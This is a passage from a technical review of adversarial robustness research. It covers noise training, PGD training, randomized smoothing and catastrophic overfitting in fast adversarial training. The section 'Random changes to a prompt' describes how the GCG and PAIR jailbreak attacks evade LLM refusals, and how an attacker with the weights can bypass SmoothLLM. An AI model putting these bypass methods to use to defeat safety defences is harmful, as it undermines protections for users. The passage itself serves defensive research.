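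Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, make a counting argument about inputs. They treat natural images as points on a low-dimensional surface inside the input space. A robust classifier has to be right everywhere within ε of that surface, but training only covers balls of radius ε around the images in the training set. Suppose the surface is a flat sheet of k dimensions, and the training images form a grid just dense enough for the balls to cover the sheet itself. The share of the sheet's neighbourhood that lies inside the balls is then at most about

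(πk / 2(d − k))^(k/2)

With d = 3,072, this is 0.1% for a two-dimensional sheet and about 4 parts in a trillion for a ten-dimensional one. These values are so small because, in many dimensions, nearly all of the neighbourhood lies almost ε from the sheet. A point that is almost ε above the sheet and also some way to the side of the nearest training image is more than ε from that image.

The number of training images needed to fill the whole neighbourhood with balls grows exponentially with k, the dimension of the sheet on which the images lie. For a ten-dimensional sheet whose sides are only as long as ε, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's lower bound is about 28 trillion images.

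PGD perturbations stay inside the same balls, so this bound applies equally to adversarial training and can't explain why it works so much better than training on random perturbations. The bound also matters only if the model behaves arbitrarily outside the balls. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell themselves show that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives every input the label of the closest training image, can be right throughout the neighbourhood with far fewer samples. In one of their constructions, a method that guarantees correct answers only inside the balls needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many.

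### What if the noise is larger?

Random perturbations leave the gradient direction open because they are too small. Each random draw has a small component along the gradient, and a training run averages over millions of draws. But by the √d ratio that Fawzi and colleagues proved for linear classifiers, where d is the input dimension, random noise has to be √d times longer than a perturbation along the gradient to test the same margin. The number of directions covered in training doesn't explain the gap, because a model can become robust along a direction that never came up. For example, shrinking a linear classifier's weights protects it against every direction at once.

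Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, put this as a formula. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each pixel makes a linear model err with probability μ, the distance from the clean image to the decision boundary is

distance = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the boundary 0.23 away. Training that lowers the error rate in noise therefore has to push the boundary back.

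Random noise large enough to match the effect of the gradient-sign step would degrade the picture. In the worked example, random signs would need a size of 1.74 per pixel to move the margin as far, and pixel values only run from 0 to 1. The linear classifier would still be right about 82% of the time, because it adds up 3,072 values and much of the noise cancels, but photographs are harder to classify. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise at σ = 0.15, less than a tenth of 1.74, it reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. An ordinarily trained network gets 95% on clean test images.

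Large noise also penalises the wrong quantity if the attacker has an L-infinity budget. For a linear model, the noise penalty depends on the sum of the squared weights, while the damage from FGSM depends on the sum of their absolute values. The weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) have the same noise penalty at a given margin, but FGSM moves the score twice as far with the second set.

Ford and colleagues tested how well the linear approximation describes real networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest misclassified point. Most images lay close to the line that the formula predicts. Adversarial training and training on noise with σ up to 0.4 both increased this noise level and the distance to the nearest error, though noise training had more effect on the noise level and adversarial training on the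 distance. They conclude that training on Gaussian noise moderately improves adversarial robustness.

### The same network trained both ways

*Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (2017) recommends adding Gaussian noise to the training images, partly because it takes little computation, and argues that the noise explores many directions around each image. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, a pass through the training set took 3 seconds with either random noise or no perturbations, and 30 seconds with PGD.

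In early tests, training on random perturbations did little to protect networks against gradient-based attacks. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on images with +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel, and another with changes drawn uniformly between those limits. FGSM fooled the first on 86.2% of images and the second on 90.4%. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that several types of random noise gave no protection against adversarial examples.

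Robey and colleagues ran a fuller comparison in 2022 on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and MNIST (handwritten digits). The random noise and the attack both had an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and 0.3 on MNIST.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy under random noise | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 91.31% | 1.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | random noise | 91.15% | 1.08% |
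| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 84.15% | 47.07% |
| SVHN | ordinary | 94.28% | 2.72% |
| SVHN | random noise | 94.43% | 2.08% |
| SVHN | PGD | 91.29% | 44.89% |
| MNIST | ordinary | 98.82% | 0.01% |
| MNIST | random noise | 99.13% | 5.23% |
| MNIST | PGD | 99.10% | 94.45% |

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, noise training did not usefully improve robustness to PGD. It also improved robustness to random noise only a little, since an ordinary network is already robust to noise this small.

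Robey and colleagues' training method draws many random perturbations of each image and trains on those with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, the resulting model correctly classified at least 99% of the sampled perturbations for 88.6% of images, compared with 79.2% of images after plain noise training. But the accuracy of the model trained with their method was 0.71% under PGD.

These networks are several years old, but Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025 across 229 models, seven datasets and ten architectures, including vision transformers. Training on random noise left accuracy near zero under strong attacks in all of them. The team also retested the high-loss sampling method. Their version had 33% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 0.0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss, so the 33% mostly reflected a weakness in PGD.

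The two groups disagree about which training works better against random noise. In Robey and colleagues' 2022 table, noise training beats PGD training on noisy CIFAR-10 images by seven percentage points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is better even against random noise, with 99.63% against 99.12% at a noise radius of 0.03. Most of the disagreement arises because Robey and colleagues count every test image, while Zhang and colleagues leave out images that the model misclassifies without noise, which are more common with PGD training.

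Multiplying Zhang and colleagues' figures by each model's clean accuracy gives its accuracy on noisy versions of all images. At a radius of 0.03, the noise-trained network classifies 93% of noisy images correctly and the PGD-trained network 84%. At 0.12, four times the radius used in training, they classify 66% and 80% correctly. So PGD training gives lower accuracy than noise training when the noise is small, but it generalizes much better to noise larger than the perturbations used in training.

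These near-zero results are compatible with the moderate improvement found by Ford and colleagues, who trained with much stronger noise. Uniform noise within 8/255, which matches the attacker's budget, has a standard deviation of 0.018 per pixel, and Ford and colleagues used noise up to 22 times as strong.

### Is the training signal weak or just noisy?

These results may also arise because random draws make the weight updates erratic, in which case noise training would perhaps catch up if developers averaged over more draws. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) tests this explanation. Its method penalises the change in the model's predicted probabilities between x and x + r, without using the correct label. That change is zero when r is zero and can't be negative, so it has no first-order term, and the comparison between random and adversarial directions depends only on curvature.

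For a random r of length ε, the average penalty is ½ε² times the mean of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along d perpendicular directions. For the worst r, the penalty is ½ε² times the largest eigenvalue. If one direction is strongly curved and the others are nearly flat, the worst-case penalty is about d times the average. This gap is larger than √d, even though it doesn't include the gradient's first-order effect.

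Finding the strongly curved direction takes little computation. The method starts from a random direction, takes a tiny step along it, computes the gradient of the change in predictions there, and uses the direction of that gradient. One round was enough in the experiments. With two or four rounds, the test error on CIFAR-10 with few labels stayed at about 14.2%, which suggests that a single direction dominates the curvature.

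The adversarial version gave lower error than the random one on clean test images in every comparison:

| Task | No perturbations | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all labels | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| CIFAR-10, all labels | 6.67% | 6.30% | 5.81% |
| MNIST, 100 labels | not reported | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| SVHN, 1,000 labels | not reported | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | not reported | 18.56% | 14.87% |

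On MNIST, the updates from random perturbations were up to three times as variable as those from adversarial perturbations, relative to their average size. The researchers therefore averaged nine random draws per update, which cuts the variability to a third, and tuned the strength of the random penalty while leaving the adversarial one at its default. The random version still had higher test error and was less robust to adversarial perturbations. More draws give a better estimate of the average, but training still minimises that average. The networks were small by current standards. The test errors measure accuracy on unaltered images, so only the robustness comparison bears directly on attacks.

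### Noise with a shape

Noise can be stronger in some directions than in others. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, tested such noise on a small convolutional network that classifies pictures of clothing. They measured how attacks on the input changed the second layer's activations, including which activations changed together and by how much. They then added Gaussian noise with the same pattern to that layer and retrained the later layers on clean images. They kept the total variance of the noise the same in every condition.

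Under AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, the network with shaped noise kept 54% accuracy at an attack strength of 0.10. Noise that matched the variance of each activation but not the correlations between activations gave 37%, and equal noise in all directions gave 26%. The advantage depended on the layer, and in the first layer shaped noise did no better than equal noise (49% against 50%).

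Preble and colleagues also derived the shape from the network's response to Gaussian noise on the input, and the results were about as good as with the attack-derived shape: 69% against 72% at a strength of 0.04, and 33% against 25% at 0.18. This is probably because the first two layers amplify some directions much more than others, whether the change at the input is random or adversarial. Random input noise therefore comes out of those layers concentrated in the directions that an attack exploits. These networks were also noisy at test time, which makes an attacker's gradients less reliable, so part of the measured gain may come from a weaker attack.

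## When does random noise protect a model?

Random noise reliably protects a model when the developer also adds it at prediction time, runs many noisy copies of each input through the network, and returns the most common answer. This procedure, called randomized smoothing, comes with a proof that no perturbation shorter than a computed L2 length can change that answer, whether or not the attacker used the gradient. The guarantee covers only the most common answer, so the network may still be vulnerable when used on its own. It is also very weak for L-infinity budgets on large images.

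### Certifying a vote

Later work uses the form of the guarantee that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Their method takes any classifier, called the base classifier, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value of its input. The smoothed classifier gives an image the label that the base classifier gives most often to noisy copies of it. Nobody can compute exactly how often a deep network gives each label to the noisy copies, so the procedure estimates these frequencies.

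1. Run 100 noisy copies through the base classifier and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Run 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get the candidate label.
3. From that count, compute a lower bound p on the label's true share that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, return the label with a certified radius R = σ Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse cumulative normal. Otherwise abstain.

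If σ is 0.25 and the model labels 90,000 of the 100,000 copies "dog", the lower bound p is about 0.897, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.27, and the certified radius is about 0.32. With 99,000 votes, the radius would be 0.57. A unanimous vote would give 0.95 (about 3.8σ), the most that 100,000 copies can certify at this noise level.

The proof finds the base classifier that would help the attacker most. Adding a perturbation δ to the image moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. Among all classifiers that give "dog" a share p around the original image, the one that loses the most votes after the move is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. Its share around the perturbed image is

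Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.2 lowers the share to 68% at worst, so the answer is still "dog". At 0.32, the share can fall to 50% and the answer can change. No method can certify a larger radius from p alone, because the base classifier might be that linear classifier.

If the base classifier is linear with two classes, the vote over noisy copies of an input always agrees with it and the certified radius R equals the distance to its boundary, so smoothing adds nothing. Smoothing helps a deep network because the smoothed version is at least as robust as a linear classifier with the same error rate under noise.

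On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. A perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 brightness levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 each. Certifying larger radii requires more noise, and accuracy on clean images fell from 67% to 44% as the noise level σ rose from 0.25 to 1.0.

Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a 2019 graphics card. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can also exploit abstention, since a perturbation slightly shorter than R may make the classifier abstain by bringing the vote close to a tie.

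### The network behind the vote

The base classifier can be wrong at a point very close to the image even when the certified radius is large. If it misclassifies only a tiny region around x + δ, the vote at x + δ is still correct, because almost none of the noisy copies fall in that region. But PGD run directly on the base classifier may find that region. So a developer who trains a network on noisy images and then deploys it with a single pass per image gets no guarantee.

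The noise also has to be large. The CIFAR-10 networks that scored near zero under PGD were trained with weak Gaussian noise. Even with a unanimous vote, noise that weak could certify an L2 radius of only 0.07, while covering the usual L-infinity budget takes a radius of 1.74.

### Errors in noise and nearby errors

For linear models, Ford and colleagues gave the distance to the boundary as −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where μ is the error rate. The certified radius has the same formula, with 1 − p in place of μ. They argue from their formula that adversarial examples and errors in random noise are the same phenomenon, because noise sometimes crosses the boundary by chance and an attacker takes the shortest route to it.

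By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if any model misclassifies a share μ of the copies of an image with Gaussian noise added, at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an input it misclassifies, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This bound applies only to the noisy copies. The clean image could in principle be far from every error, or very close to an error region so thin that noise almost never hits it.

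For clean images the relation is therefore empirical. Of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks that roughly followed it, the adversarially trained one deviated most. Its errors were farther away than its error rate in noise predicted. The relation did not hold on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model resists small L-infinity perturbations but classified only 78.2% of images correctly in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary model. It appears to have learned to round pixels towards black or white, which makes it highly nonlinear.

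Where the relation holds, an ImageNet model would need an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵ in noise with σ = 0.6 to keep the nearest error more than 5.0 away. The network that Ford and colleagues trained on such noise misclassified about 40% of noisy test images.

### Training the vote against an attacker

Training the base classifier with both noise and adversarial perturbations works better than training it with noise alone. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, kept the certification procedure but changed the training. For each image, they drew a few noise samples, used PGD or a similar attack to find a perturbation that lowers the average probability of the correct label across the noisy copies, and trained on noisy copies of the perturbed image.

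The attack has to target the loss of the average probability rather than the average of the losses. Suppose the model gives the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01 on two noisy copies of an input. Pushing the second down to 0.0001 doubles the average loss, from 2.4 to 4.7, but barely changes the average probability, from 0.455 to 0.450. An attacker who maximises the average loss can therefore use the whole budget on copies that the model already misclassifies. Cohen and colleagues had suggested an attack that maximises the average loss and found it ineffective.

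Certified accuracy rose at every radius. On ImageNet, it rose from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at 2.0. On CIFAR-10, the gain was 12 to 16 percentage points at radii up to 1.0. These figures use the best model at each radius from a large set of training settings, but Salman and colleagues also found gains when they compared models at the same noise level. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier, without noise in the attack, gave noticeably lower certified accuracy. The vote requires a base classifier that is right on most noisy copies throughout a neighbourhood, and neither training with noise alone nor ordinary PGD training directly optimizes for that.

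### Certified results since 2025

Recent systems clean up each noisy copy before classifying it. A diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise, does this in one step, so the developer can start from an ordinary pretrained classifier. But the cleaned images differ somewhat from real ones. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) address this difference in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They draw random noise, use a gradient to change it in the direction that raises the classifier's loss after cleaning, and train the classifier on the result.

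On ImageNet they certified 74% of images at a radius of 0.5, 64% at 1.0 and 29% at 3.0. Fine-tuning the same system on purely random noise gave 68%, 59% and 22%. They tested only 100 ImageNet images, so the lead at 0.5 is six images. The gain on CIFAR-10 was measured on 500 images. The table compares certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the 2019 results.

| Training of the base classifier | Radius 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
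|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise (2019) | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% |
| Attack on the vote (2019) | 73% | 58% | 48% | 38% |
| Attack on the vote, with extra training data (2019) | 81% | 63% | 52% | 37% |
| Denoiser, random noise (retested 2025) | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Denoiser, gradient-chosen noise (2025) | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

At small radii, the 2019 method with extra data is still level or ahead.

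Each entry uses whichever noise level works best at that radius, but a deployed system has to choose one. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) report that a pretrained CIFAR-10 system with σ = 0.25 certified 57% of images at a radius of 0.5 but none at 1.0. With σ = 1.0, it certified 32% at 0.5 and 19% at 1.0. They address this by using one vote to choose the noise level for each image and a second to choose the label. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, because the guarantee requires the noise level to stay the same for every perturbation it covers.

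After fine-tuning, this system certified 45% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5 and 3% at 2.5, using about 60% more computation. On ImageNet it certified 60.6% at 0.5 and 17.0% at 2.0. A pretrained system with σ fixed at 0.5 did slightly better at radii up to 1.5 (64.4% at 0.5) but certified nothing at 2.0. Choosing the noise for each image widens the range of radii a single system can cover, but somewhat reduces accuracy at smaller radii.

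### L-infinity budgets in high dimensions

An L-infinity budget of ε allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to ε√d, where d is the number of input values, so an L2 radius of r guarantees an L-infinity radius of only r/√d. This guarantee is still useful for small budgets on CIFAR-10, where Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of images at 2/255, which needs an L2 radius of 0.435. At 8/255 their best models certified about 25%. Adversarially trained models reach roughly 70% under attack at that budget, but without a proof.

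For an ImageNet image, √d is 388, so the L2 radius of 3.0 at which the best 2025 system certified 29% of images corresponds to an L-infinity radius of about 2/255. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 would need an L2 radius of 12.2. Even if the model gave all 100,000 noisy copies the same label, certifying that radius would require a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range of pixel values (0 to 1).

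Other kinds of noise don't remove this limit. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that for a broad class of noise distributions, the largest certifiable L-infinity radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of input dimensions. The limit shrinks faster, as 1/d, for uniform noise inside an L-infinity ball, even though this noise has the same shape as the attack budget. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify L-infinity Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) gives the same result in terms of the noise needed to certify a fixed radius. The standard deviation of that noise has to grow in proportion to √d on 99% of the pixels, until the noise obscures the image.

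These results leave two ways to improve. One is to use higher-resolution images, which Cohen and colleagues point out tolerate more noise. Doubling the width and height lets a network average four pixels where it had one, which halves the noise, so σ can double. But √d doubles too, so the L-infinity radius stays constant at best. The other is to base the certificate on more information about the base classifier than its accuracy in noise, since the limit in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) applies only to methods that use nothing else.

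*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a bound of the same form for L2 radii, with a factor of 5/√d. However, for Gaussian noise with fixed σ, the bound stays near 5σ at any resolution, because the factor multiplies the typical length of the noise, which grows as √d.

### A single noisy copy at test time

Adding noise once, without a vote, takes almost no extra computation but gives little protection. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, added random noise to images that an attacker had already perturbed. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models in their main comparison, the noise raised accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 2.0 percentage points. The best model's accuracy rose from 66.2% to 67.8%.

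Results on an undefended network show how misleading such a test can be. Noise raised the network's accuracy from 0.04% to 84% under FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, but accuracy under PGD stayed at 0%. FAB stops just past the decision boundary, so noise often moves the image back across it, whereas PGD uses the largest perturbation allowed and ends well past the boundary. Wu and colleagues also replaced the noise with a gradient-directed correction, which raised the best model's accuracy under AutoAttack to 72.7%. In all these tests, the attacker did not account for the defence when computing the perturbation, so the gains are upper bounds.

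Attackers who do account for the randomness can average their gradients over it. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke several defences that transform the image before classification, including one that randomly resizes and pads it. Ford and colleagues later found that defences of this kind didn't improve accuracy on images with Gaussian noise either. This fits their view that a real gain in robustness should usually improve accuracy both under attack and in Gaussian noise.

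### Random changes to a prompt

Text has no direct equivalent of a small Gaussian perturbation, so *SmoothLLM* (2023) changes characters at random instead. It makes several copies of a prompt, alters a share of the characters in each, and runs the language model on all of them. It then takes a majority vote on whether the replies comply with a harmful request and returns a reply that agrees with the majority.

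SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of GCG, the gradient-guided suffix attack, to below 1%. GCG suffixes are usually nonsense strings that stop working when a few characters change. A filter that rejects improbable text also brought GCG's success rate close to zero, so SmoothLLM's result depends heavily on how fragile the attack is.

PAIR is harder to stop with random character changes because it uses a second language model to rewrite the request in ordinary language until the target complies, and the meaning of such a prompt mostly survives a few typing errors. SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces SmoothLLM's character changes with ones that preserve meaning. On three models, it reports a better balance between blocking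 attacks and answering ordinary requests than earlier defences.

There is little evidence about gradient-based attackers who know about the vote. Nobody can differentiate through random character changes, and GCG attacks adapted to SmoothLLM were no stronger than those built against the undefended model, though the adapted attack may just have been poor. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) tests a newer defence with PAIR as the only adaptive attack, because that defence can't be differentiated through either. An attacker who can download the model's weights can bypass the vote by running the gradient attack on the undefended model.

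## Does training on gradient-directed perturbations close the gap?

Adversarial training closes most of the gap if the attack used in training is strong enough. The best CIFAR-10 model in the RobustBench tables classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack, while an undefended model scores 0% under AutoAttack. But a network trained on FGSM perturbations, which also use the gradient, can lose all its accuracy against PGD within one pass through the training data, even as its accuracy against FGSM rises.

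### How FGSM training collapses

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this failure catastrophic overfitting. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM perturbations with a budget of 8/255. It classified 85.18% of images correctly when they were clean and 0.00% under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts. They recovered some robustness by running a short PGD attack on one batch of training images after each epoch (one pass through the training set) and stopping training when accuracy under that attack suddenly dropped. The resulting network had 38.86% accuracy under PGD, but only 71.14% on clean images.

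Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed the collapse on test images. It came around epoch 23:

| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Gradient alignment is the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget around it. If the loss is linear inside the budget, the alignment is 1 and FGSM finds the worst perturbation. At an alignment of 0.05, the two gradients are nearly perpendicular, so the gradient at the image barely predicts the gradient elsewhere in the budget. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD never exceeded that under FGSM by more than 5%, so a single step was good enough.

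A simple example shows how one step can miss the worst point. Suppose all pixel values move together by t brightness levels in the direction that FGSM picks, and the loss along the way is

L(t) = 0.2 + 0.8t − 0.1t²

At the clean image the loss is 0.2, so the network gives the correct label a probability of 82%. The slope is positive, so FGSM moves the full eight levels. The loss there is again 0.2, and the attack appears to have failed. Halfway, at four levels, the loss is 1.8 and the probability of the correct label is 17%. PGD with steps of two levels reaches this peak in two steps.

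FGSM training never uses the image at the peak. It lowers the loss at t = 8, where the loss is already low, so the network in effect trains on easy images. Wong and colleagues found a sign of such peaks in real networks. PGD's pixel changes tended to lie between zero and the limit in a collapsed network, but close to the limit in a robust one.

A network can reduce its loss on FGSM examples in two ways. It can flatten the loss throughout the perturbation budget, which makes it robust, or it can curve the loss so that the FGSM step ends at a point where the loss is low. In the second case, the perturbation may even help the network classify the example, since the attacker computes the gradient with the correct label and the perturbation can carry information about that label. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that shortly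 before a collapse, a few of the training perturbations begin to lower the loss they were meant to raise. A method that penalises these abnormal examples prevented the collapse with little overhead. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the collapse as related to backdoor attacks, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern.

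The collapse can happen even in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced it in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, which are small patterns of weights that the network slides across the image. One filter had become an edge detector, which strongly amplifies pixel-level noise. A small change to the image therefore switched many of that filter's outputs on or off and changed the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

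### The collapse batch by batch

Most training logs record accuracy once per epoch, which makes the collapse look instantaneous. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) retrained an FGSM network and saved its weights much more often. The collapse took about 75 batches, roughly a fifth of an epoch. Over one 100-batch interval, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

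There was a short warning. In the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, the cosine between the direction of the training attack and that of PGD fell gradually from 0.79 to 0.32. Some images also lost their protection early. About 16% of the images that had been robust became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image, and these tended to be images on which the network had a small margin to begin with. A weak attack gave no warning at all, since accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%. (This is a case of gradient masking.)

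Pan also kept a running average of the weights over recent batches. The averaged network kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones removed 69% to 77% of the robustness, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path. Pan concludes that the weights drift into the collapse along a direction in which the training loss hardly changes, so training can't correct the drift.

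The flat training loss is hard to reconcile with the doubling of FGSM accuracy in the 2020 experiment, which should lower the loss considerably. Label smoothing, which Pan's training setup uses to discourage overconfident predictions, may explain part of the difference. It keeps the loss well above zero even for a network that gets every answer right, so any improvement looks smaller as a percentage.

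### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues found a remedy that adds very little computation. They move the image to a random point within the budget before computing the gradient, then take the FGSM step and clip the result to the budget. This raised accuracy under PGD from 0.00% to 44.01% with a step of 8/255, and to 46.06% with a step of 10/255. With a step of 16/255, accuracy collapsed again.

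They thought the random start worked by making the perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM moves every pixel by exactly the maximum, so the network is trained only on the corners of the allowed region. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by running ordinary ten-step PGD training and pushing every perturbation out to a corner. The resulting network had 50.64% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.48% for the usual version, so training only on corners does not cause the collapse.

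Their own explanation is that the random start makes the perturbation shorter. Noise and gradient step partly cancel, and clipping removes any excess. For a step of α and a budget of ε, the typical L2 length is

√d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

With α = 1.25ε this is about 0.89ε√d, the length of a plain FGSM step of about 7/255. The error of a linear approximation grows with the square of the distance, so curvature causes less error over a shorter step. To test this, they trained with plain FGSM steps of 7/255. Accuracy under PGD was 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. Plain steps of 8/255 gave 36.35%. All three figures come from runs stopped before any collapse.

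*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers a different account, that the random start helps training recover after a collapse has begun. The researchers left out the random start and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever robustness dropped. The network collapsed and recovered several times but ended up robust. The two accounts are compatible, because a shorter perturbation could make a collapse less likely and a random start could help undo one.

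A random start gives FGSM training only limited protection against collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that on CIFAR-10 it raised the largest budget at which FGSM training works from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was 0%. Longer training brings the collapse back even at smaller budgets. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that the random start delayed it from epoch 20 to epoch 70. On ImageNet with a budget of 6/255, FGSM training with a random start collapsed to 0.1% accuracy while plain FGSM training kept 20.6%, though each was run only once.

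Noise-augmented FGSM (N-FGSM) draws its noise from a range wider than the budget and doesn't clip the result. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) reports that this prevents the collapse. If the gradient step keeps its full size, the perturbation is longer than in plain FGSM, so shorter perturbations can't be the whole reason that noise helps. Noise probably also helps because the step starts and ends in a different place on every draw. A network that bends the loss around one endpoint gains little when the next endpoint is far away. N-FGSM still differs from training on random noise alone, because the noise only varies where the attack measures the gradient, and the gradient supplies the harmful direction.

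### Straighter gradients or more steps

GradAlign, the remedy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose, acts on the curvature directly. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · (1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η)))

where η is random noise within the budget and λ sets the strength. The penalty is zero if the two gradients point the same way. It keeps the loss close enough to linear for one step to find a nearly worst perturbation. The cost is about three times that of plain FGSM training, because the developer has to differentiate through a gradient.

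Taking more steps also helps, since each step relies on the slopes over a shorter distance. But a few large steps can fail in the same way as one. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies under PGD at budgets of 8/255 and 16/255 were:

| Training | Accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
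| Two-step PGD | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| Two-step PGD with GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.04% | 33.24% |

Each network was attacked with the same perturbation budget used in its training. The 9.92% for two-step PGD is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 14 points, so some runs collapsed and others didn't. GradAlign made no useful difference to two-step PGD at 8/255, where there was no collapse to prevent.

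Since 2020, researchers have proposed many other fast methods. Some change the step size during training, and *SORA* (2026) describes one from 2025 that sets it separately for each image according to how similar the starting noise is to the gradient. The published results are hard to compare because the networks and training schedules differ. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty methods and trained them all on the same small network, a ResNet-18, without extra data. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 they obtained:

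| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 min |
| FGSM with random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 min |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 min |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 min |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 min |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 min |

LIET, from 2025, is a single-step method that removes information about the label during training. Plain FGSM doesn't score zero here because Pan and Yao report each run at the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD on held-out images, which comes before any collapse. Even so, some methods remained unreliable, such as ELLE, which averaged 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25 points across three runs.

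Training with a single gradient step can now match training with many steps in a third to a half of the time, if something else keeps the loss from curving. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, LIET scored 19.9% and PGD with weight averaging scored 19.8%, but LIET took only 40% as long to train.

Pan's later study uses the running average of the weights to prevent collapse. Its training method penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. When accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops by more than a set amount, the developer replaces the current weights with their running average. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this reset, and none did with it. The final network scored 50.45% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the method scored 27.15% with roughly half the computation of PGD training with weight averaging, which scored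 26.90%.

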